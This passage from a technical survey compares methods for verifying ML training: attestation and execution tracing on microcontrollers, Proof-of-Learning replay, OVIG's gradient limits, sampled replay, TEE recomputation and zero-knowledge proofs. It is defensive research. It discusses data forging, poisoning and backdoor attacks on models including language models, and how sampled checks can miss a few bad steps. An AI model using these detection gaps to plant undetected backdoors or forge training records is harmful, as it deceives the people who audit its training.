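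Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes put the overhead at around 2.6%, based on a fixed delay of about 0.6 seconds and a training run of about 23 seconds on larger datasets. With only 120 readings, the same delay adds about 21% to the training time. Neither percentage includes collecting the data. The largest dataset in that comparison, 10 KB, corresponds to about 14 months of hourly readings. Proving the collection of its roughly 10,000 readings, at 0.68 seconds each, would take almost two hours.

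An operator can save time by hashing less memory. Hashing time is proportional to the size of the program memory, so hashing 32 KB should take about 0.08 seconds. The forecasting program uses only 57 KB of the 256 KB that SLAPP hashes. If the hardware could block code from running in the rest, the device could skip hashing the rest and save about three-quarters of the hashing time.

The choice of signature makes an even bigger difference. In a separate test with a simple sensor function, one proof took 0.67 seconds with a secret key shared with the server, about 1 second with an ordinary public-key signature, and about 20 seconds with a signature designed to resist quantum computers. At 20 seconds each, 120 readings would take 40 minutes. The shared key is fastest, but the server could use it to forge a proof, so an outside auditor who doesn't trust the server couldn't rely on the proofs.

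Keeping the training function outside the TEE saves memory but not time. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes found that the same training took 3.76 seconds whether it ran inside or outside the Secure world. Running it inside used 32 KB of the Secure world's working memory instead of 4.7 KB, and 71.3 KB of its permanent storage instead of 17.4 KB.

### Recording the path on a microcontroller

SLAPP doesn't record an execution trace. TRACES does, and Caulfield and colleagues tested it on the same model of board. The slowdown depended mainly on how often each program branched:

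| Program | Time without reporting code | Time with reporting code | Branches, calls and returns | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic sensor | 0.2 ms | 0.4 ms | 1,015 | 56 bytes |
| Syringe pump | 0.8 ms | 1.8 ms | 654 | 1,400 bytes |
| GPS | 0.4 ms | 3.0 ms | 649 | 2,596 bytes |
| Checksum | 1.2 ms | 9.4 ms | 2,051 | 8,204 bytes |
| Array search | 0.6 ms | 13.4 ms | 3,225 | 12,900 bytes |

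In the last three programs, each branch, call or return added about 4 microseconds and 4 bytes. The ultrasonic sensor's program needed only 56 bytes for 1,015 events because most of its branches came from simple loops. TRACES records such a loop once, with the number of repetitions.

Sending the log took longer than making it. The total time from the server's request to the last report rose by 12.5 to 268 milliseconds, and the programs with the longest logs had the longest delays. The logs were sent over a cable, and a sensor with a slow radio link would need longer.

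The same figures allow a rough estimate of tracing's overhead in training. If the eight-neuron LSTM branched as often as the checksum program, its 3.07 seconds of training would contain about 5 million events. Recording them would add about 21 seconds and produce 21 MB of log, 80 times the board's working memory, so the device would have to stop repeatedly to send part of the log. Logging every iteration would be impractical, but a training program consists largely of loops over arrays, so loop counters could shorten the log a great deal.

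### Ways to make tracing cheaper

OAT has the lowest published overhead of the systems compared here. Sun and colleagues found that it slowed five programs by an average of 2.7%. Its reports were 10 to 913 bytes long, and the recorder used less than 10 KB of memory.

However, the 2.7% figure is a poor guide to training. Sun and colleagues tested programs that controlled pumps, lights and motors. These produced an average of about 1,500 recorded events over nearly seven seconds, or roughly 220 per second, while the checksum program in the TRACES tests produced about 1.7 million per second. *ENOLA* reports that OAT's overhead rises to 546% when it covers whole programs instead of selected operations. Sun and colleagues also ran their tests on a HiKey board, which runs Linux and is considerably more powerful than a microcontroller.

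A short log can also mean more work for the server. OAT's verifier took 1.89 seconds per operation on average, because it has to reconstruct the path. For the syringe pump, checking a 69-byte report took 5.6 seconds. If 100 federated devices each sent a report that took that long to check, one verifier checking them in turn would need over nine minutes per round. Sentinel's logs are far larger, but the server checks each one in a few milliseconds.

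#### Letting the hardware record

Some ARM microcontrollers already contain a circuit, meant mainly for debugging, that can record branches while the program runs at full speed. *RAP-Track* (Joia Neto, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes) uses it to replace most of the reporting code. The circuit writes the source and destination of each jump to a small buffer, so the program doesn't have to enter the Secure world every time.

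Left on all the time, the circuit records far too much, including jumps that can only ever go to one place. In Joia Neto and colleagues' tests, this made the logs 1.9 to 217 times as large as those from reporting code. Their solution rearranges the program before it runs:

1. A tool finds every branch whose destination the verifier can't work out from the code, such as an indirect call.
2. It moves these branches to a separate area of memory and puts a fixed jump to the new location in their place.
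3. A second circuit, which monitors the address of the current instruction, turns recording on when the program enters that area and off when it leaves.
4. When the buffer is full, the processor switches to the Secure world, which sends a partial report and lets the program continue.

RAP-Track increased processor cycles by 2% to 62%, compared with 7% to 1,309% for TRACES on the same programs. The test board's buffer holds only 4 KB, but for most of the programs the whole log fit in it.

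This approach looks promising for small training programs. RAP-Track doesn't log simple loops that always run the same number of times, and many of the loops over an eight-neuron layer could be of this kind. The hardware also records compiled code directly, so it could trace the arithmetic routines that Sentinel's interpreter can't observe. But like any record of the execution path, it would miss a changed gradient.

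#### Counting instead of listing

ENOLA reduces the amount of data the device has to send by counting how many times each block of code ran instead of listing events in order. It also keeps two running hashes, one for branches and calls and one for returns, which let the verifier check the order. The processor computes these hashes with a built-in feature originally designed to protect memory addresses.

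The report's size therefore depends on how many different blocks the program used, not on how long it ran. On a standard set of small test programs, the reports averaged 397 bytes, compared with 21,009 for Blast, an earlier system that logs a numbered path through each function. For one program that searches an archive, the report was 1,072 bytes, compared with 257,756 for Blast.

Counting how often each block runs would suit training because every step repeats the same blocks. Training for five epochs instead of one would change the counts but barely lengthen the report, whereas the budget above assumes that Sentinel's log would grow fivefold. However, the verifier has to search for an order of events that fits the counts and hashes. This could take extremely long in the worst case, though a regular training loop should leave few orders to try.

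ENOLA's weak point is how much it slows programs down. Run time on the test programs increased by an average of between 279% and 432%, depending on the compiler settings, although moving the syringe in a pump program took only 1.3% longer. With one common setting, switching into the Secure world accounted for only about a quarter of the overhead, so faster switching would leave most of it in place. *ENOLA* suggests using the hardware trace buffer to replace some of the added code.

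The table summarizes the four methods. The percentages come from different programs and processors, so only the figures for TRACES and RAP-Track are directly comparable.

| System | How it saves time or space | Increase in run time | Size of log or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAT | One bit per branch and one hash for all returns | 2.7% on average for selected operations | 10–913 bytes |
| TRACES | One entry and a counter for a repeated loop | 7–1,309% | 56–12,900 bytes |
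| RAP-Track | Hardware records only the unpredictable branches | 2–62% | Under 4 KB for most programs |
| ENOLA | A count for each block of code and two hashes | 279–432% on average | 397 bytes on average |

### The same problem on larger machines

VerifiableFL, the system that signs a record for each training task, avoids most of this overhead by recording much less often. Guo and colleagues tested it on cloud servers with four participants. For five medium and large models, including the language models BERT and GPT-2, it reduced training speed by less than 10% compared with unprotected training. Ordinary confidential virtual machines, without the signed records, already reduced it by up to 6%.

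Each signature took only 3 milliseconds, and hashing 1 GB of data took 686 milliseconds. The SLAPP board needs about as long to hash 256 KB, so the server hashes data more than 3,500 times as fast. Most of VerifiableFL's overhead comes from running each task in its own virtual machine and moving the model between these machines. Reading from protected storage was also slow, with throughput 62% lower than from an ordinary disk.

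The overhead rose to 29% for LeNet, a small image classifier, because training was so short that the fixed part of the overhead was large by comparison. SLAPP's results follow the same pattern. A percentage measured on a long training run will therefore underestimate the overhead on a device that trains a small model for a few seconds.

### Costs that the tests did not cover

Zhang and colleagues did not report energy use, and the increase in run time may understate how much energy monitoring added. Their recorder ran in parallel with training, so if it used a second processor core, it could have consumed energy without slowing training.

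Their longest run lasted 21 seconds, which is too short to show much about the effects of heat. In the budget above, a device trains for 91 seconds per round and about 46 minutes in total. A small board without a fan may slow down from heat before training ends. Longer runs could also fill the recorder's memory, which wouldn't happen in a single epoch.

The results are averages over 64 runs, with no indication of how much the runs varied. For a server with a deadline, the slowest runs matter more than the average. The tests also don't include the time it takes to send reports over a real network.

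Accelerators could make the relative overhead of monitoring much higher. If a graphics chip cut MobileNet's training time from 15.20 to 3 seconds and the script issued the same commands, monitoring might still add about 3 seconds, an overhead of about 100% instead of 20%.

The figures for Sentinel also apply only to the checks that Zhang and colleagues built. Hashing the dataset, the optimizer's stored values or the final weights would add more overhead. Energy use is even harder to predict for the microcontroller designs, because the RAP-Track and ENOLA prototypes ran on reprogrammable chips configured to behave like ARM processors. Such chips use different amounts of power from the finished product.

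### Measuring a real deployment

An operator can get more useful figures by testing the actual model on the actual device. The following procedure separates the costs that the published averages combine:

1. **Fix the workload.** Use the production model, number of examples, batch size and local epochs. Test the slowest type of device in the fleet, with its normal case, power supply and network connection.

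2. **Build four versions.** The first is the plain training program. The second adds the reporting code but discards its messages before they reach the TEE. The third sends the messages to the recorder, and the fourth also hashes, signs and transmits the report. The difference between each version and the one before it gives the cost of that stage.

3. **Repeat the runs in mixed order.** Running all the plain versions first would give them a cooler processor. Report the median and the slowest 5% as well as the average.

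4. **Measure more than elapsed time.** Record the processor time on every core, the peak memory use in both the ordinary system and the TEE, and the size of the log. Measure energy with a meter on the power supply, and note the temperature and clock speed throughout.

5. **Separate fixed from growing costs.** Test at least three dataset sizes and several numbers of epochs, then fit the results to a simple formula:

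   extra time = a + b × examples × epochs

For MobileNet on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' results give a b of about 12 milliseconds and an a close to zero. SLAPP's overhead for a training run is almost entirely a, about 0.65 seconds. If the points don't fit a straight line, the operator shouldn't use the formula to predict the overhead of longer runs.

6. **Run a complete session.** Train for the full number of rounds and compare the last round with the first. A slower last round may mean that the processor is overheating or that the recorder isn't clearing its memory.

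7. **Load the server.** Send it reports from as many devices as will take part in a round, all at the same time. Include the longest log that an honest device could produce, and some malformed ones, since an attacker might try to keep the verifier busy.

8. **Count rejected honest updates.** When the server wrongly rejects an update, the device has wasted the whole round's training. In the budget above, each false rejection wastes 91 seconds of computing, six times the cost of monitoring that round.

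The operator can then base the round's deadline on the slowest monitored runs, including the time to send the log. If too many devices would miss it, reducing the local epochs from five to four would save about 18 seconds per round, slightly more than the monitor adds, though training might need more rounds.

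## Re-running or proving parts of the computation

If malware corrupts device A's backward pass while it runs, a monitor that checks only which operation wrote each value will accept the resulting gradient of 18. Someone has to repeat the calculation or check a mathematical proof of it to discover that the gradient should have been −18.

Repeating all of the training would take as much compute as the original run, so most schemes repeat only a sample. The designer has to decide how closely the two results must agree and who repeats the sample, because that party needs the data.

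### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a scheme that much of the later work on replay builds on. They wanted to settle disputes over who trained a model, and to check machines that do part of the training for someone else. As it trains, the prover keeps:

- a checkpoint every k steps, which is a saved copy of the weights;
- a list of the examples in each batch, with a hash of those examples; and
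- the hyperparameters.

The verifier later loads one of the checkpoints, repeats the next k steps with the recorded batches, and compares its own weights, W′, with the prover's next checkpoint, W. It accepts that stretch of training if the distance between them is within a tolerance δ:

distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

If device A claims that one step took its weight from 2 to 1.82, the verifier repeats the step, gets 2.18, and finds a distance of 0.36 between the two results. To save time, the verifier checks only the few largest weight changes in each epoch, because Jia and colleagues expected a faked record to contain unusually large jumps.

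The checkpoints are needed because small differences build up over a run. Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run from the same starting weights with the same batches. They measured the gap between the two results as a share of the distance between two models trained independently. The gap was about 0.1% after one step but 95.5% after the full run, so the repeat was nearly as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Saving a checkpoint once per epoch, which many trainers do anyway, kept the gap well below that.

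Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) reported in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that later attacks defeated this form of verification. All seven of the scheme's designers co-wrote the paper.

### Why replay needs a tolerance

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

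Training adds up enormous numbers of products, and a GPU divides the work among many cores. The order of the additions depends on the chip and the software library's routine. Libraries often choose the routine by running a quick speed test just before the calculation, so even the same GPU can give slightly different results on different runs.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured these differences in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They recorded every step of several training runs, recomputed each step ten times, and noted the largest distance between the original and recomputed weights. The table shows the approximate results for a small classifier of handwritten digits.

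| Where they recomputed the step | Ordinary settings | Deterministic settings |
|---|---|---|
| On the same GPU | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| On a different model of GPU | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

Deterministic settings make the library use the same routine every time, but different GPUs still produce different results. Training in 16-bit formats, which are faster but less precise, made these differences up to about 1,000 times larger.

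A verifier therefore can't use one tolerance for every case. If it measures a difference of 10⁻⁸ on its own GPU and uses that as the limit, it will reject an honest prover with a different GPU. It can demand an exact match only if it has the prover's hardware and software. For a fleet of identical Raspberry Pi boards, the server's operator might meet this condition by keeping one board for checking, although Suliman and colleagues tested only GPUs. An exact match also depends on the library. When Jia and colleagues turned on deterministic settings in PyTorch, the gap after a full run fell only from 95.5% to 56.9%.

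### Swapping the data in the record

A tolerance gives a prover some room to cheat. In data forging, the prover replaces a batch in its record with different examples that produce nearly the same update, and blames the remaining gap on rounding. A company might do this to deny that it trained on someone's private records. A device that trained on poisoned images might report clean ones to the verifier.

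Forging is easy for device A's one-weight model. An example with x = 1 and a correct answer of 11 gives a gradient of 2 × (2 − 11) × 1 = −18, the same as the real example's. But a real model has thousands or billions of weights, and the forged batch has to match the gradient for all of them at once.

Suliman and colleagues found that existing forging methods produce errors too large to pass as rounding differences between honest runs. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the error was usually at least 10,000 times the largest such difference. With the least precise 16-bit format, it was still about 100 times that difference. A verifier who has carefully measured the differences between honest runs would therefore reject the forged record.

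Replacing a single example in a large batch is harder to detect because the other examples dominate the average gradient. The error ranged from about ten times the honest difference to nearly 100,000 times, depending on the example and the stage of training. With the least precise format and one example replaced out of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than an honest difference. But someone who wants to remove an example from the record has to replace it in every epoch, including early ones, when forging tends to work worst.

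Suliman and colleagues also asked whether a perfect forgery is possible. In the simple networks they analysed, infinitely many batches may produce the same gradient, but most of them contain impossible values, such as pixels outside the range 0 to 255. They suspect that finding a valid one is computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it. A verifier doesn't need to rely on this unproven assumption if the prover commits to its dataset before training, though the commitment doesn't show that the data are good.

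### Comparing gradients instead of weights

A long stretch of training between checkpoints saves storage, but honest differences have more time to grow, so the verifier has to allow a larger distance. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, address this problem for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. Their system works as follows:

1. The owner publishes the starting model, data, batch order, random seeds and settings. Apart from rounding, honest training can then follow only one path.
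2. The provider trains the model and saves its state every s steps, including any stored values that the optimizer needs to continue.
3. The provider posts hashes of the finished model and the saved states on a blockchain, a public record that it can't later change.
4. A random draw selects some of the intervals between saved states. The provider can't predict the draw.
5. The members of a committee load the state at the start of each selected interval and repeat its s steps.
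6. Each member then computes two gradients on the same batch, one at its own final weights and one at the provider's, and compares them.

For device A, suppose the committee's replay ends at a weight of 2.18 and the provider claims 1.82. The weights differ by only 0.36, but the gradients at those weights on A's example are −14.76 and −21.24, a difference of 6.48. With a single weight, comparing gradients is no better than comparing weights, because honest rounding differences grow by the same factor. In a larger model, comparing gradients emphasizes weight changes that affect the model's errors over those that hardly matter.

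Su and colleagues decided how much difference to allow by repeating honest training on ten kinds of GPU. For each number in the gradient, they recorded the largest difference between honest runs, then ranked these differences and noted the values at a series of percentiles. The deployed limits are three times those values. An interval passes only if its differences stay within the limit at every percentile, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the gradient. The check uses many percentiles because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a small part of the gradient.

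### Tests of the gradient limits

Su and colleagues tested OVIG on two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), an image classifier and an image generator. They set the initial limits from the first 100 steps of honest training and applied them to the next 3,000, wrongly rejecting at most 0.43% of those steps. They then tripled the limits.

The researchers then simulated providers that skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, secretly used lower numerical precision, or altered the input data. For each model, they attacked 200 of 1,000 intervals. OVIG rejected every attacked interval and accepted every honest one. When the committee checked single steps, the differences were typically at least 700 times the limit.

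In a more demanding test, an attacker who knew OVIG's limits tried to change selected predictions while staying within them, and changed none. Without any check, the attack changed 86% of the selected predictions in Qwen3-4B and all of them in BERT-large and the image classifier. In a separate test without these limits, the attacker changed all ten selected predictions of the image classifier, but its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the attack.

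The table shows how often the same kind of attack succeeded when the verifier limited the distance between the weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, and when it used OVIG's gradient limits.

| Steps between checkpoints | Qwen3-4B, weight distance | BERT-large, weight distance | Image classifier, weight distance | All three models, OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
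| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

The comparison covers only the two rules for judging a replay. Su and colleagues set the distance limit with their own method and did not reproduce the whole Proof-of-Learning system. They also devised the attack themselves, so a different one might do better against OVIG. Their claims don't cover deviations too small to show up in the gradient, or attacks that tamper directly with the optimizer's stored values, such as Adam's running averages.

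The 0% applies only to intervals that the committee opens. Even a perfect comparison can't detect an attack in an interval that nobody replays.

### How many bad intervals a sample can catch

Suppose a run has K intervals, of which b are bad, and the verifier opens q at random. It misses the attack only if every interval it opens is good. The chance that the first one is good is (K − b) / K. If it is, K − 1 intervals remain, of which K − b − 1 are good, so the chance that the next is also good is (K − b − 1) / (K − 1). Continuing in this way for all q intervals gives:

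P(catch) = 1 − C(K − b, q) / C(K, q)

C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q items from n. The formula assumes that the verifier always recognises a bad interval when it replays one.

In Su and colleagues' main cost example, training takes a million steps with a checkpoint every 2,000, which makes 500 intervals. The committee opens 25 of them, or 5%.

| Bad intervals out of 500 | Chance that the verifier opens at least one |
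|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 99.7% |

If only one interval is bad, a verifier that opens 25 of the 500 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten bad intervals, the verifier would have to open 129, more than a quarter of the run. To have the same chance of finding a single bad interval, it would have to open 475.

Sampling therefore works well against a provider who cheats to save money. Skipping the work in a tenth of the intervals saves at most a tenth of the cost, and the verifier catches it 93% of the time. Sampling works badly against an attacker who needs only one bad interval, such as one who trains honestly and then replaces the final weights. The verifier can always open the last interval as well as the random ones, but the attacker could then change the weights earlier and hope the change survives the honest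 steps that follow.

OVIG partly compensates with a deposit that the provider loses if it fails the check. The deposit has to grow with the provider's possible gain from cheating. Under Su and colleagues' formula, it grows by about $21 for each extra dollar of gain if the verifier has a 5% chance of catching a cheating provider and a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest one. A deposit won't deter a provider that values a working backdoor more than any sum it could lose.

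Opening more intervals also gives an honest provider more chances to fail. When Su and colleagues set the limits on one text dataset and applied them to another, the limits wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest intervals in the worst case. At that rate, if the errors were independent and one rejection were enough to fail a provider, a check of 25 intervals would fail an honest provider about 24% of the time.

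In the overhead example, OVIG added 14.3% to the computing needed for unverified training. Opening the same share of the run with a checkpoint at every step would have multiplied the total by 16.5, because the committee would have to load and authenticate so many states. Longer intervals between checkpoints also cut the provider's storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. The run adjusted only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's roughly 4 billion weights, so fine-tuning the whole model would need much larger checkpoints.

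### Replaying steps on the trainer's own machine

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid storing most checkpoints by replaying steps while training is still under way. Their aim is to let researchers prove how they trained a model without making others repeat the run. The software records every step but replays only about 1% of them:

1. Before the step, it records a short fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the optimizer's state and the batch.
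2. After the step, it records new fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state.
3. It derives a random number from the record to decide whether to replay the step. By then, the trainer can no longer change what it did.
4. If the step is selected, the software repeats it from a temporary copy of the earlier state and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, so that nobody can remove or reorder steps later.

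The fingerprint of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, has to be quick enough to compute at every step. The software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much smaller matrix and hashes the result. Suppose a model has two weights, 2.18 and 0.5, and the sketch is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, or 1.708. Changing only the first weight always changes the sketch. An attacker could cancel that change by adjusting the second weight, but with a larger sketch, the attacker has to adjust many weights together. The software also checks individual weights at random, and this check is more likely to find a changed weight when the attacker has changed many.

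Each step has the same independent chance p of being replayed, so the chance of catching at least one of m bad steps is:

P(catch) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If the software checks each step with 1% probability, it has a 1% chance of catching a single bad step, a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 bad steps, and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300. A device that took 240 steps in a round, all of them bad, would still go undetected about 9% of the time.

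Liu and Sharma report that checking 1% of steps catches nearly all attacks that add or replace enough data to poison a model. This result depends on the changes being spread evenly over the run, as theirs were. At that rate of checking, 250 undeclared documents would have a 92% chance of being detected if they were in 250 different steps, but only a 1% chance if they all fitted into one batch. If the trainer declared the poisoned documents as part of its dataset, the replay would match and the check would miss them.

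In a test that split a model with 2.02 billion weights across two data-centre GPUs, training with the system took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory per GPU on average. In the fastest set-ups, the software reduced the delay by copying data while the GPUs were communicating. A single small board has no such communication pauses, so it could not save time this way.

The scheme depends on the attestor, the program that takes the fingerprints, chooses the steps to replay and signs the record. It runs on the trainer's machine, where the trainer controls the training script, data, memory and storage. The security proof assumes a cryptographic method of showing that the attestor ran correctly. To save time, the actual software instead disguises the attestor's code and keys, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate the program, copy its code or change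 it unnoticed. A trainer that did any of these could sign a false record without replaying anything. A TEE could protect the attestor better than disguise alone, if the TEE is itself secure.

### Why a server shouldn't replay a device's training

The server needs the training data to repeat a step, so replay by the server would defeat much of the purpose of federated learning. OVIG assumes that the committee can see the data, and Su and colleagues leave privacy for future work. In Proof-of-Learning, a prover with private data can withhold it until the verifier asks for particular examples, which the prover must then hand over.

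Even a light check would reveal a lot. Suppose a device has 600 images and trains for 20 epochs in batches of 50, shuffling the images each time. The server repeats one random step per epoch, about 8% of the training. In each epoch, an image has an 11 in 12 chance of not being in the selected batch, so the share of images that the server sees by the end is:

1 − (11/12)²⁰ = 82%

The server would receive about 495 of the 600 images.

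Storage is another difficulty. To let the server pick any step, the device has to keep the model's state after every one of the 240 steps. For MobileNetV3-Small, the image classifier in Sentinel's tests, the saved weights alone would take about 1.5 GB, and Adam's two running averages would triple that. The device could save the state less often, but the server would then repeat more steps for each check and see more of the data.

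### Recomputing samples inside a TEE

A TEE on the device could repeat the computation without sending the data anywhere. Ge, Qu and colleagues (*Towards TEE-Certified DP*, 2026) built a system like this for companies that promise differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. The training program caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might be tempted to leave it out and claim to have added it.

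Running the whole training inside the processor's TEE would prevent this, but it would be slow because the TEE can't use an ordinary GPU securely. Ge and colleagues divide the work:

1. The TEE keeps the weights, the optimizer's state and the source of randomness.
2. The GPU, which the verifier doesn't trust, calculates each example's gradient, caps its size and returns the average.
3. The TEE rejects the average if it is larger than the cap allows. On randomly chosen steps, it also repeats the calculation on the same batch and compares the results.
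4. The TEE adds the noise and updates the weights itself.

The TEE doesn't reveal to the GPU in advance which steps it will check. The TEE also performs every update, so malware outside it can't replace the finished weights just before signing, an attack that Sentinel may miss.

In Ge and colleagues' language-model tests, this system took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training on a GPU. Running everything inside the TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

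The chance of catching a dishonest GPU follows the same formula as in *Training Witnesses*. If the TEE checked 5% of steps, for example, it would catch a GPU with one bad step 5% of the time and a GPU with 50 bad steps 92% of the time. Ge and colleagues accept that fewer than 50 bad steps may go undetected, which is at most 1% of the run in their tests. In their simulations, attackers who used that many bad steps to make the model more accurate gained less than one percentage point in every test but one, where they gained 2.3. This result doesn't show whether the limit prevents backdoors, which an attacker might be able to plant in fewer steps. The limit may also be too loose to protect privacy. In their worst-case calculation, a few bad steps aimed at one person could multiply the privacy loss by hundreds, although they measured no extra leakage from the attacks they tested.

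The TEE and the GPU also round differently, so the check needs a tolerance. A dishonest GPU could alter its results by the full tolerance at every step, and these small changes could add up. Ge and colleagues therefore keep a running total of the differences the TEE measures and stop the training if it exceeds a limit. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, honest differences are usually 0.0001 and the limit on the total is 1. An honest GPU could pass about 10,000 checks, but one that always used the full tolerance would be stopped after about 100. When a difference is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation at higher precision to see whether rounding explains it.

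The same idea could fill a gap in Sentinel. The recorder would still check every step's path, and the TEE would occasionally repeat a backward pass. If malware had changed the prediction error from −3 to 3, a TEE check of that step would give −18, where the training program got 18. The TEE would need to confirm that it had the same batch as the training program, for instance by comparing hashes.

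Memory would limit this on small devices, because sampling reduces how often the TEE has to repeat a step but not how much memory the step needs. Even the lightest workload in Sentinel's tests used over 600 MB in total. A TEE could save memory by processing one example at a time, but this doesn't work for MobileNet, whose normalisation layers use statistics from the whole batch. On the microcontroller that Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes used for SLAPP, the model was small enough to fit, and training took the same time inside the Secure world as outside, so sampling would offer little advantage over running all of the training inside. Sampling is more useful when the untrusted processor is much faster than the TEE, as a GPU is.

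### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets the server check the arithmetic without seeing the data, repeating the work or trusting the device's hardware. The device first makes a commitment to its data, then proves that the calculation satisfies a set of equations. For device A's step, the equations would be:

g = 2 × (w × x − y) × x

w_new = w − 0.01 × g

The server has w = 2 and w_new = 2.18. The proof shows that the committed values of x and y satisfy both equations and reveals nothing else about them. The commitment is necessary because many other examples, such as x = 1 with an answer of 11, would also satisfy the equations. The server may still be able to infer something about the data from the update.

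The equations use whole numbers, so the program has to convert every value first, for example by storing 2.18 as 218. Everyone then gets exactly the same result, so the verifier doesn't have to allow for rounding differences.

Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) how such proofs handle the two main kinds of calculation in a neural network. The first is matrix multiplication, which adds up long lists of products. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a total without adding up the list itself. The verifier sends the prover a series of random challenges, each of which halves the size of the problem, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A prover that started with a wrong total would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer along the way. The second kind is functions that are awkward to write as equations. For these, the prover shows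 that each pair of input and output appears in a table of correct values.

A proof is quick to check but slow to make, because the prover has to account for every intermediate value, including every gradient, and works with much larger numbers than ordinary training does. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

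The table gives the published proving times that Xia and colleagues collected, plus two earlier ones from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The systems prove different things on different hardware, so the figures show only the general scale.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One full training step (Kaizen) | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
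| A run with differential privacy | Image classifier for CIFAR-10 | About 100 hours |
| The privacy rules for one example in one step (VeriDP) | Up to 11.2 million weights | 0.34–8.5 seconds on one processor core |
| One fine-tuning step (VFT) | Size not reported | 17–31 seconds on two to four 80 GB GPUs |
| One fine-tuning step (VeriLoRA) | 3 to 13 billion weights | 2–4 minutes on one 80 GB GPU |

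VeriLoRA covers a low-compute kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Even so, each proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step it verifies. At two minutes per proof, proving the million steps in OVIG's example would take nearly four years on one GPU.

For a federated device that takes 240 steps per round, proofs at Kaizen's speed would take 60 hours. The device processes 12,000 examples in a round, so VeriDP would take between a little over an hour and about 28 hours. A Raspberry Pi would probably need much longer. Handing the work to a more powerful machine wouldn't solve the problem, because that machine would have to see the private data.

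Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving a property of the finished model instead of proving its training. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor picks some test text, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit it. The trainer then proves how well the model predicts the text. For the operations they measured, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The time doesn't depend on how long the training took. However, a backdoored model could pass unless the test text contained the trigger.

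A server that needs evidence about the training could instead request proofs of a random sample of steps. The device would first commit to its state after every step, and the server would then choose which steps the device had to prove. Proving 12 of the 240 steps would take three hours at Kaizen's speed and give the server a 5% chance of catching a single bad step.
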